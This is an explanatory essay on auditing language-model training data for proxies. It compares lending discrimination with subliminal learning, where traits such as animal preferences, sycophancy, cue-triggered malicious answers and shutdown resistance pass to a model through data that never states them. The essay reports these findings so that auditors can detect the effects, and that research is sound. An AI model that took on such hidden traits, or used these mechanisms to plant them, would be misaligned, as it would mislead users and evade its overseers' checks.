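# Auditing Training Data for Proxies: How Language Models Acquire Preferences That No Example States

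## Proxies in discrimination research and in language model training

A proxy variable, or proxy, is a feature that carries information about another attribute and can stand in for it. The textbook example is a bank that builds a model to decide who gets a loan. Because the law forbids decisions based on race, the bank leaves race out of the data but includes postcodes. In a segregated city, postcodes reveal much of the omitted information about race, so the model can treat applicants differently by race, the hidden attribute, without receiving it as an input.

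Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn in a similar way, because the text they are trained on carries traces of whoever or whatever produced it. A model can therefore acquire an unstated preference, meaning one that no training example expresses. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a model trained only on number sequences from a model that preferred owls began to pick owls as its favourite animal. Discrimination researchers have studied hidden attributes for decades and have built tests for finding them. Some of those tests work on training text with little change, but others rest on assumptions that hold for a loan application and fail for a language model.

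### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two ways a lender can discriminate: disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lending company Upstart, defines disparate treatment as using demographic information, or proxies for it, to make decisions. An example is a bank that marks applicants down for being Black. Disparate impact occurs when a procedure that looks neutral produces markedly different outcomes for different groups. For example, a bank that requires ten years at the same address may turn away far more applicants from one group than from another, even if it never considered race.

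Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether using a proxy, such as a postcode, counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, limit disparate treatment to the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute, and deal with correlated features under disparate impact. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, agree that US law requires intent or an explicit classification. But they argue that the European counterpart of disparate treatment, direct discrimination, needs no intent and can cover a proxy with an "inextricable" link to the protected attribute. The distinction matters in court because a company can often justify disparate impact but almost never direct discrimination. For language models, it is more useful to count decisions based on a proxy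 as treatment. Usually nobody intends a model's unstated preferences, so a definition that required intent would exclude most of them.

### Why deleting the protected column does not help

Redlining, the refusal of services to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race or ethnicity, was a deliberate use of a proxy. A machine-learning model can produce the same result without anyone planning it. Weerts and colleagues explain that if the outcome a model predicts is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

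Suppose a town has two postcodes of equal size, one 90% white and 10% Black, the other the reverse, and a bank's loan officers used to approve 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. A new model is trained on those decisions with the race column deleted. It learns that the approval rate was 76% in the mostly white postcode (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%) and 44% in the mostly Black one. If it then approves everyone whose postcode had a rate above 50%, it accepts all applicants from the first postcode and none from the second, so 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants get a loan. The gap in approval rates grows from 40 percentage points under the loan officers to 80 under the model.

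Deleting the postcode as well doesn't solve the problem, because surnames and occupations can carry the same information, as Sharma points out. Features that reveal little separately can also reveal more in combination. Weerts and colleagues call such a combination a complex proxy, and they give the hypothetical example of a school that used to take only boys and later became mixed. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man.

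None of this means that every feature which could reveal race is doing so inside the model. Weerts and colleagues separate proxy capacity, which is how well one can recover the hidden attribute from a feature or set of features, from proxy use, which is the model's actual reliance on that feature when it produces an output. Datta and colleagues make the difference concrete with four imaginary banks:

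- A bank that looks at race directly.
- A bank that lends only in ZIP codes (US postcodes) with mostly white residents.
- A bank that also selects by ZIP code, but from a list that mixes white and Black areas, so that the selection has nothing to do with race.
- A bank that favours white ZIP codes and then hides it, by making extra offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline. Its offers no longer correlate with race.

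An auditor who checked only whether ZIP codes reveal race would wrongly accuse the bank with the mixed list, while one who compared only the offers would clear the bank that padded its figures. Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use as requiring both a strong association with the protected attribute and a causal influence on the output.

Even then, someone has to judge whether the use is wrong. US law, they note, does not treat hairstyle as a proxy even where it correlates highly with race. Lenders likewise still use credit scores, which differ between demographic groups, because the industry has agreed they are acceptable.

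### The stages of language model training

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a model introduced in May 2026, describes this data in general terms as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. So even pretraining data may include text from a model with its own tendencies.

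Pretraining produces a model that can continue a text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers all the training that follows. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often made of prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. Developers also use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the one a rater preferred marked. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The rater may be a person (Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks) or another model. Current practice adds more steps. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training Claude on synthetic documents that fit its constitution, the company's written account of the values Claude should have. It combines these with example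 answers to difficult questions and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.

Post-training datasets come from different places and teams, and that alone can create accidental correlations. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe post-training data as an assembly of separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in the coding chunk are unusually formal, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. The choice of examples alone can also carry a hidden attribute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that scores preference pairs by how much a secret instruction would raise a model's leaning towards the preferred answer, then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Training on those pairs strengthened the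 trait named in the instruction more than training on a random selection did.

### What it means to say that a model prefers something

Saying that a model prefers dolphins describes its answers and implies nothing about feelings or an inner life. Gisler and colleagues measured such a preference by asking a model 50 questions about favourite animals. They asked each question 200 times because a model's answers vary between runs. For each question, they calculated the share of answers that named the animal, then averaged these shares.

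Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on paraphrases of ordinary sentences about topics such as microscopes and software updates. Another copy (the teacher) wrote the paraphrases under an instruction to love dolphins. The fine-tuned copy's (the student's) raw share of dolphin answers would be misleading by itself, because the model already named dolphins in 31.8% of its answers before any extra training. For comparison, they trained a second student on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction. The first student named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the second. Since both students went through the same procedure, the difference comes from the teacher's instruction rather than from fine-tuning itself. The shift was smaller for eagles, at 11.1 points, and too small to tell from chance for owls.

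Anthropic takes a similar approach to its own models' values. It measures how the values Claude expresses differ between versions, and hopes to connect the differences to particular training decisions.

### How the two fields correspond

The hidden attribute in lending is a protected trait, while in training data it is usually an attitude or trait of the data's source, which may be the person who wrote the text, the rater who chose between two answers, or the model that generated the answers. Features of the text, such as its wording, format or length, correspond to the applicant's features, and the model's answer corresponds to the loan decision.

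| Lending | Language model training | The dolphin experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute, such as race | Attitude or trait of the data's source | The teacher's instruction to love dolphins |
| Applicant feature, such as postcode | Textual feature, such as phrasing | Whatever sets the teacher's paraphrases apart from the control's |
| Loan decision | Model's answer | The animal that the student names |
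| Deleting the race column | Filtering out text that mentions the attitude | Discarding paraphrases with dolphin-related words |

The last row pairs filtering text with deleting the protected column, which discrimination researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Gisler and colleagues kept only paraphrases that contained no keyword for the animal and that a judging model rated as almost perfectly faithful to the original sentence. The trained model still acquired the preference. Presumably the filter failed for the same reason that deleting the column fails, which is that something correlated with the attribute remained in the data, though they did not investigate what it was.

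### Where the correspondence breaks

Some language models, like credit models, use a proxy each time they make a decision. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model that learned to judge restaurant reviews from a skewed sample, in which every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. The model learned to predict a positive verdict whenever the word "ambiance" appeared. An auditor could detect this by adding the word to a review, or removing it, and checking whether the prediction changes.

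The dolphin preference has no such input to remove. The paraphrases appeared only in the student's training data, and a question about its favourite animal doesn't contain them. Datta and colleagues count a feature as influential if changing it, with the other inputs fixed, can change the output. Applying their test to the words of that question would never identify the paraphrases. Because the influence came through the training data, the equivalent experiment is to change the data and train again. Researchers call this ablation, and it takes far more compute than editing a prompt.

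Sharma proposes a system for language models in which a classifier would estimate, from a user's text, how likely the user is to belong to some demographic group, and a second component would rewrite texts that reveal too much. The proposal addresses a real problem. Hofmann and colleagues, whom Sharma cites, found that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. But screening the user's text cannot detect a preference that the model had before the user typed anything.

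Unconditional preferences and cue-triggered behaviour need different tests. An unconditional preference appears on ordinary prompts, with no reminder of the training data, while cue-triggered behaviour appears only when the prompt shares some feature with the examples that taught it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced a very clear example of cue-triggering. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, to the question "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a remark about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing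 trip. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, did not drop.

The same training examples can produce broad or narrow misbehavior, depending on the other data in the mix. Betley and colleagues had shown that a model trained only on insecure computer code gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, and GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. At that mix, the rate was 25% when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, so an auditor who used only the standard questions would have passed the model.

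To detect an unconditional preference, the auditor needs many neutral questions and a control model. To detect cue-triggered behaviour, the auditor needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, and somebody has to guess the cue, which can be very hard. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 could mistake a parent's message about a son locked in his room for a riddle. Probably no one would have put either prompt on a checklist, and Murray and colleagues built an automated search to find such cases.

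Text is hard to audit for proxies because it has no fixed list of features, whereas a loan file has columns that an auditor can test one after another. Murray and colleagues make up for the missing columns with plain English descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian", extracted from a large set of training prompts. This is a sensible substitute, but the list can include only features that some person or model has described. When Gisler and colleagues compared the vocabulary of their two sets of paraphrases, one of the differences that looked suggestive was the word "wave", which appeared five times in the dolphin-lover's set and once in the other, out of 10,000 samples. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a proxy. Datta and colleagues remark that, given enough input features, one can expect any protected attribute to be predictable from all of them together.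 Text has an almost unlimited number of features, so high proxy capacity somewhere in a large dataset is almost certain and proves little by itself.

In discrimination research, the person with the hidden attribute is also the person harmed by the decision, such as a rejected applicant. In training data, the attribute belongs to a writer, a rater or a teacher model, but the people affected are later users, who may have nothing in common with that source. It is therefore not obvious which groups a disparate impact test should compare.

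Race and sex are protected because legislators named them, for employment in Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act and for credit and housing in other laws. No statute lists the attitudes that matter in a language model. The nearest equivalent is a developer's statement of how its model should behave, such as Claude's constitution, which the company can rewrite when it likes. A fondness for dolphins is harmless, contempt for some group of users is not, and many habits that a model picks up from its raters, such as politeness, are what the developer wanted. In Datta and colleagues' method, an algorithm finds proxy uses and human experts then decide which are wrong. Auditors of language models have to make much of that judgement at the start, because otherwise they do not know what to test for.

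### The order of an audit

An audit therefore begins by naming the attribute, a particular attitude or trait that the source of the data may have had. The auditor then tests which features of the text reveal that attribute and how strongly. Next, the auditor tests the trained model on ordinary prompts and on prompts with suspected cues, always against a control. A proxy in the data and a matching preference in the model could still be a coincidence, so the auditor has to establish cause, most directly by ablation. It makes sense to repair the data only after that, by removing, rebalancing or rewriting the part responsible, and then to test again. Sharma includes a similar check in the workflow for lenders, in which an adjusted feature goes back into the model only if it no longer counts as a proxy and still improves accuracy.

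In practice, many audits will start with a strange answer from a finished model, because that is often the first sign of trouble. Murray and colleagues work backwards from such answers to the training examples behind them.

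## How training instils a preference that no example states

To trace a strange answer back to the training data, an auditor needs some idea of how data can cause it. Researchers have found three ways this can happen. A model may infer what kind of person would have written its examples and start to behave like that person. It may pick up the traits of another model that generated them. Or it may learn from many ordinary examples that each lean slightly in the same direction.

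### Inferring who is speaking

Predicting text well requires some sense of who wrote it, because a retired sailor and a tax lawyer would finish the same sentence differently. Pretraining therefore teaches a model about many kinds of writer, and a narrow set of fine-tuning examples can push it towards one of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, and the models sometimes took on the persona of someone from the period when those names were used.

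The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues has the same structure. Syla and Li (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The training data paired requests for code with answers that contained security vulnerabilities, while the test questions asked for advice, preferences or reactions to hypothetical situations. They suggest that the training moved the model in a generally malicious direction instead of teaching it only to write bad code. Nief and colleagues cite later work that reproduced the effect across several model families and sizes.

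Several weak clues could together identify a speaker. Suppose that one programmer in 10,000 is malicious, and that a malicious programmer is three times as likely as any other to write code with a certain flaw (a Bayes factor of three). One flawed program raises the odds of malice only from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. But ten independent flawed programs by the same person multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes them roughly 6 to 1 in favour of malice. Fine-tuning need not perform this calculation literally. It raises the probability of all the examples together, and a single shift towards "malicious programmer" does that.

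Some evidence suggests that models learn traits from their training data. Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, lists a result in which models fine-tuned on a narrow behaviour could name the trait, although the training data never named it. The new persona may appear only in some contexts. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat in the training data, the model gave almost no malicious answers to plain questions, but gave them again when asked for Python formatting. Presumably it had learned that the malicious persona appears only alongside code.

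### Learning from another model's output

A careful reviewer could guess the hidden attribute in both of those datasets, since the bird names look old and the code has visible vulnerabilities, but lists of numbers contain no such clue. For the owl experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue number sequences. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. According to Gisler and colleagues, this copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

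A student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from teacher-written data that has no readable connection to the trait, an effect Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning. They found it with preferences for various animals and trees, and with data made up of numbers, computer code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor classification by other language models reliably revealed the traits in the data.

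Instructing a model to love owls changes its internal state whenever it writes, even when it writes only numbers. If the model would normally continue a certain list with 347 in 1.0% of cases, the instruction might raise that to 1.1%. Nobody could notice this in a single list, but fine-tuning a student model on thousands of these lists pushes it to match the shifted probabilities. Because the student began as a copy of the teacher model that wrote the lists, the easiest way to match them may be to reproduce the internal change that the instruction caused, which also affects answers about animals.

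Cloud and colleagues prove a related theorem. If student and teacher start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. Because the theorem covers only one step, it does not establish how far a whole training run will move the student or which traits will become visible. They also demonstrate the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the digit classes.

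Other researchers have tried to find which parts of the data carry the preference. Zur and colleagues proposed that certain numbers are entangled with certain animals, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference was still transmitted when they left out the entangled numbers. They traced it to the positions in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would continue differently. Nief and colleagues report that excluding those positions from training eliminated the effect.

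Gisler and colleagues trained students on paraphrases, which are closer than numbers to the text that developers normally train on. Neutral sentences paraphrased by a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. In a second experiment, the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. The teacher had to paraphrase insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, without softening them. The student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control student did. For eagles, the insults produced a larger shift (12.8 points) than the neutral sentences did (11.1 points).

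Frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain this. The control student learned from paraphrases of the same insults written by a teacher with no instruction, and it named dolphins in 34.4% of answers, too close to the untrained model's 31.8% to rule out chance. Toned-down insults are also unlikely to explain it, because a second judging model and a manual check of the paraphrases it flagged found only seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins, 0.3% of the accepted sample. The effect is uneven, however, with shifts of only 2.6 points for elephants and 2.1 for wolves when the sentences were neutral. All of these results come from one small model.

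Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, removed the biased writer. They had a neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. They measured how much this instruction raised the probability of each continuation, then marked the one with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained the neutral model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. As a check, they trained another copy on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The table gives the change in preference for the judge's animal, in points, compared with a student whose judge had no favourite.

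| Judge's animal | Judge's labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 |

Swapping the labels reversed the effect for cats and lions, which is good evidence that the judge's choices caused it. Magistrali and colleagues stress that each pair's label carries only one bit. I think this understates the judge's influence, because its scores also determined which two of the five continuations were used to train the student. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five continuations, so each choice can carry up to 4.3 bits.

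The result also depended on access to the judge's probabilities. Judges in real training usually output their choice as text, and when Magistrali and colleagues used text choices, the results were weak and mixed. With the ordinary model as judge, students with swapped labels beat the control more often than correctly labelled students did for all three animals.

### Adding up weak correlations

In the judge experiment, a neutral model wrote every number, and selection alone introduced the bias. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) show that selection can do the same with ordinary text. They started with Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants, picked out the pairs that leaned most towards a chosen trait, and removed any with an obvious connection to it. When the trait was answering in Spanish, for example, they kept only English text, and a student fine-tuned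 on that subset still answered in Spanish. Other subsets made a student talk like a tyrant or bring up a favourite animal. Shetty, a co-author, gives the example of a student whose advice on personal budgeting mentioned "the elephant in the bushes".

Their explanation starts with the system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before the user's message. Write P(r | p, s) for the probability that the model gives answer r to prompt p under system prompt s. The central assumption is that a list of numbers φ(s) can represent each system prompt, and another list ψ(p, r) can represent each prompt together with its answer, so that

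log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Pictured as arrows, the lists have a positive inner product when they point in broadly the same direction and a negative one when they point in broadly opposite directions.

A trait then becomes a direction. Let s be an instruction to love owls and ∅ an empty system prompt. The instruction moves the model by v = φ(s) − φ(∅), and subtracting one log-probability from the other gives

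log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p, ∅) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

This quantity is the example's alignment with the trait, and it can also serve as an audit score. An alignment of 0.1 means the owl instruction makes the answer about 10% more likely, since e^0.1 is roughly 1.105. "I love owls" has a high alignment, while a pancake recipe has one close to zero, but probably not exactly zero.

Fine-tuning raises the sum of the examples' log-probabilities. Suppose that the example vectors ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ψₙ stay fixed during training and only the model's default position changes, from φ(∅) to φ′(∅). The sum is then approximately

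φ′(∅) · (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)

and training moves the default position along the sum of the example vectors. If that sum has a positive inner product with v, part of the move is in the owl direction. The model becomes likelier to give the answers it would have given under the owl instruction, even though nobody gives it that instruction.

As written, the last expression could grow without limit, because φ′(∅) could keep getting longer. But real probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. An example therefore changes the model only to the extent that it differs from what the model would have written anyway, so the derivation is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

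Tiny alignments can matter when a dataset is large. Suppose that a dataset's examples have an average alignment of 0.1 with the owl direction, measured relative to the model's usual answers, and that individual values follow a bell curve around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The total alignment grows in proportion to the number of examples, but the random variation in that total grows only with the square root of the number, because independent noise partly cancels out.

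| Examples | Expected total alignment | Typical noise in the total | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 62% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | 99.9% |

A reviewer who looked at one example would do little better than chance, while 1,000 examples together almost always point towards owls. This holds only if the noise is independent across examples. If the 1,000 examples were really ten groups of 100 near-copies, the noise within each group would not cancel, and the typical noise in the total would be about 316, enough to hide the signal.

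Preference pairs suit this mechanism because training responds to the difference between the two answers' vectors, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that datasets of example answers work less well because they are often less varied and their vectors tend to share a strong pull towards some other behaviour.

### How well the assumptions hold

The inner-product formula has the most direct support. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), whose results Syla and Li summarise, arranged log-probabilities in large tables with a row for each context and a column for each continuation. If lists of d numbers are enough for the formula, such a table has a rank of about d, so it is far simpler than its size suggests. Across a range of modern models, the approximation error fell steadily as d grew, and about 10,000 numbers captured much of the structure. This pattern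 emerged during pretraining. But an approximation can be good overall and still be wrong by more than 0.1 on a typical example. The argument holds only if these errors are unrelated to the trait, so that they average out like other noise.

There is less evidence that the example vectors stay fixed while the default position moves. Syla and Li call this a working hypothesis, and the main evidence for it is that its predictions have often come true.

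One of those predictions is that data selected with one model will affect another if the two represent the same text in similar ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tested this by using a small OLMo 2 model to score 740,000 preference pairs for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and for misalignment. The researchers then trained five student models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs for each trait. The trait grew stronger even in the four students unrelated to the scoring model, so different models seem to represent ordinary preference data similarly enough for the effect to transfer.

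The derivation also needs the examples to lean the same way, and in these experiments they did because researchers had chosen them. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found something similar in data that nobody had selected for a trait. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They took factual questions that the model answered correctly, had a user object, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. It switched in 12% of cases before preference training and in 32% afterwards.

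No example in the preference data showed the assistant abandoning a correct answer. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in 11 of those. The preferred answers also did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%).

The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. The signal was also spread across many pairs. The model needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect, and removing the 60,000 that looked most responsible did not reduce it.

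This looks very much like weak correlations adding up, but Qwen3-32B differs from its small relative in far more than sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation between students. But larger models in these families are often more sycophantic, so a student may just be learning to resemble a larger model. The selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues also failed on this data. The pairs it ranked most sycophantic raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points compared with random pairs, although the same method worked on Tulu 2.5. Blank, Ying and colleagues conclude that the signal is diffuse. If every pair leans towards sycophancy by about the same small amount, ranking them would barely separate them. But the ranking may have measured something other than giving in to an objection.

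### The dispute over subliminal learning

Researchers disagree about how general the number-sequence effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and learns a correction built from pairs of thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats came through most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. Nief and colleagues point out that a student could memorise which digits are common. At the right rank, it seems to learn the teacher's preference as a shortcut instead.

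The preference also depended on a cue in the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model with a rank-32 LoRA on data from a teacher that preferred wolves, using the default system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen. Under the same prompt, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

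In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined what the student learns. They recorded a model's internal activations with and without an instruction to love an animal, and took the average difference. Adding this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations makes the model behave much as if it had the instruction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The student did acquire the preference when they gave the teacher the vector instead of the instruction. The student also developed a similar vector of its own, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

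The steering account also explains why preferences for some animals do not transfer. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference tended not to transfer if the animal's vector had little effect on the original model. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector had no effect and the preference did not transfer. Like the log-linear derivation, the steering account treats an instruction as a direction and fine-tuning as a move along it. But a steering vector is a direction in one model's activations, while the log-linear directions concern output probabilities, and many models may share them.

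The results from full fine-tuning are the hardest to reconcile with the view that subliminal learning is a general effect. Under full fine-tuning, Nief and colleagues saw the preference vanish, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found no transfer in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3. The second group also found that students learn steering vectors more weakly and less consistently when all the weights can change, which fits their account. The simple log-linear derivation cannot explain the failure because it does not account for which weights training can change.

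Still, "LoRA artifact" is too narrow a description. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a digit classifier trained without LoRA. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes two Llama 3 models that barely changed under standard LoRA training but acquired the preference when the researchers skipped LoRA and trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each piece of text into numbers. Some of the strongest results, including those on paraphrases, come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose its method, so we can't tell from them whether the effect requires LoRA. The effect seems to depend on which parts of the model can change, and by how much.

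Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. They did see transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. The LoRA account does not explain why transfer depends on the model family. The steering account predicts it, because a vector's effects on unrelated text are specific to the model. When Blank, Bhatia and colleagues steered OLMo 3 with its own trait vectors, it became worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had written under the same traits.

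Preference data does transfer traits between model families. Aden-Ali and colleagues report such transfer, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* confirms it, and the sycophancy in OLMo 3 came from Qwen teachers. Draganov and colleagues also found transfer between families when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, although Gisler and colleagues note that some associations with the trait remained in those answers after filtering. The most likely explanation is that number sequences carry traces that only models closely related to the teacher can pick up, and only under certain kinds of training, while ordinary language carries correlations that many models share. The failures under full fine-tuning came from number sequences, so they are weak evidence about preference data.

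Data can carry a trait even when a student trained on it does not acquire that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search for the system prompt that best predicts a dataset of numbers. For Qwen2.5, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal, and the method also worked on datasets that had barely changed the students trained on them. Such data has high proxy capacity whether or not a given student acquires the preference, and a different training method could instil it.

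## Choosing the attitude to test for and labelling it in the data

An audit can start with an attribute from a list made in advance or with one found through an open search for anything the data might teach.

### Naming an attitude or searching without one

A test for one named attitude can miss other changes in a model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) extended the number-sequence experiments from animals to actors and politicians in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They had no established rule for choosing which names to test, so they picked a mix that models gave often, occasionally and rarely, and they acknowledge that this involved judgement. They also sorted every answer by type. Qwen2.5-7B normally declined to name a favourite politician in about 20–25% of its answers, but it declined less often after training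 on numbers from a teacher that loved a particular politician. An auditor who counted only names would have found the new favourite but missed the drop in refusals.

An open search avoids a fixed list, but it depends on someone guessing well. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets, each of which raises one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or steering users towards academic careers. They then asked language models to read the data and predict the effect. Given the list of eight, all three auditing models missed the target behaviour in 20% of the datasets. Without the list, an auditor had four guesses per dataset, and in 19% of cases none matched. Both figures are somewhat too high, because most datasets induce more than one behaviour and naming one of the others counted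 as wrong.

In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers picked a behaviour that the dataset really induced; random guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 86% on the same datasets. But it picked the target behaviour in only 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of those datasets happened to induce.

It makes sense to use an open search to suggest attitudes and a targeted test to measure each one. Tools that search a trained model without a named target can suggest more. The measurement then needs fresh prompts, because checking 100 harmless attitudes at the usual 5% significance level should produce about five false alarms.

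### Making an attitude measurable

Ye and colleagues measure each behaviour with a rubric and 75 to 96 prompts. A judging model scores each answer 1 for a clear match with the rubric, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.2 for a faint one and 0 for none. The rubric includes worked examples and instructions to score the position the answer takes and ignore suggestive words.

The prompts need as much care as the rubric. To test whether a model encourages drink-driving, Ye and colleagues first wrote prompts that asked for permission to drive after drinking. A model that reassures users about everything would score highly on these. In the final version, 48 of the 80 prompts ask about things like a dull commute or a night out without mentioning drink-driving, so a model scores on them only if it brings up the idea itself.

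Some models show the behaviour before any extra training, so the auditor needs a base rate. Ye and colleagues take four answers per prompt from the model before fine-tuning and average the scores. To get a confidence interval, they redraw the prompts at random, with repeats allowed, redraw the four answers within each prompt, and recompute the average. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. A dataset counts as inducing the behaviour only if the fine-tuned model scores above the top of that interval. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model they used, had a base rate of 0.102 for drink-driving and exactly zero for threatening the user. With a base rate of zero, a single answer showing the behaviour would be enough for a dataset to pass, so they also require at least three.

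Ye and colleagues think that so many of their datasets induced "resisting shutdown" because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with those prompts, which it used to answer with disclaimers. A control model fine-tuned on neutral data, like the one in the dolphin experiment, would help show whether fine-tuning on any data has this effect.

Sampling many answers to the same questions can make a result look more certain than it is. Gisler and colleagues collected 10,000 answers per model from only 50 questions. If they had treated all the answers as independent, the 2.6-point gap in dolphin answers between the untrained model and the student trained on neutrally paraphrased insults would have looked conclusive, because chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 10,000 times. They instead calculated the gap for each question and measured how much it varied between questions.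 By that test, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The second test is the relevant one for an auditor who wants to know whether a preference extends beyond the questions on the list.

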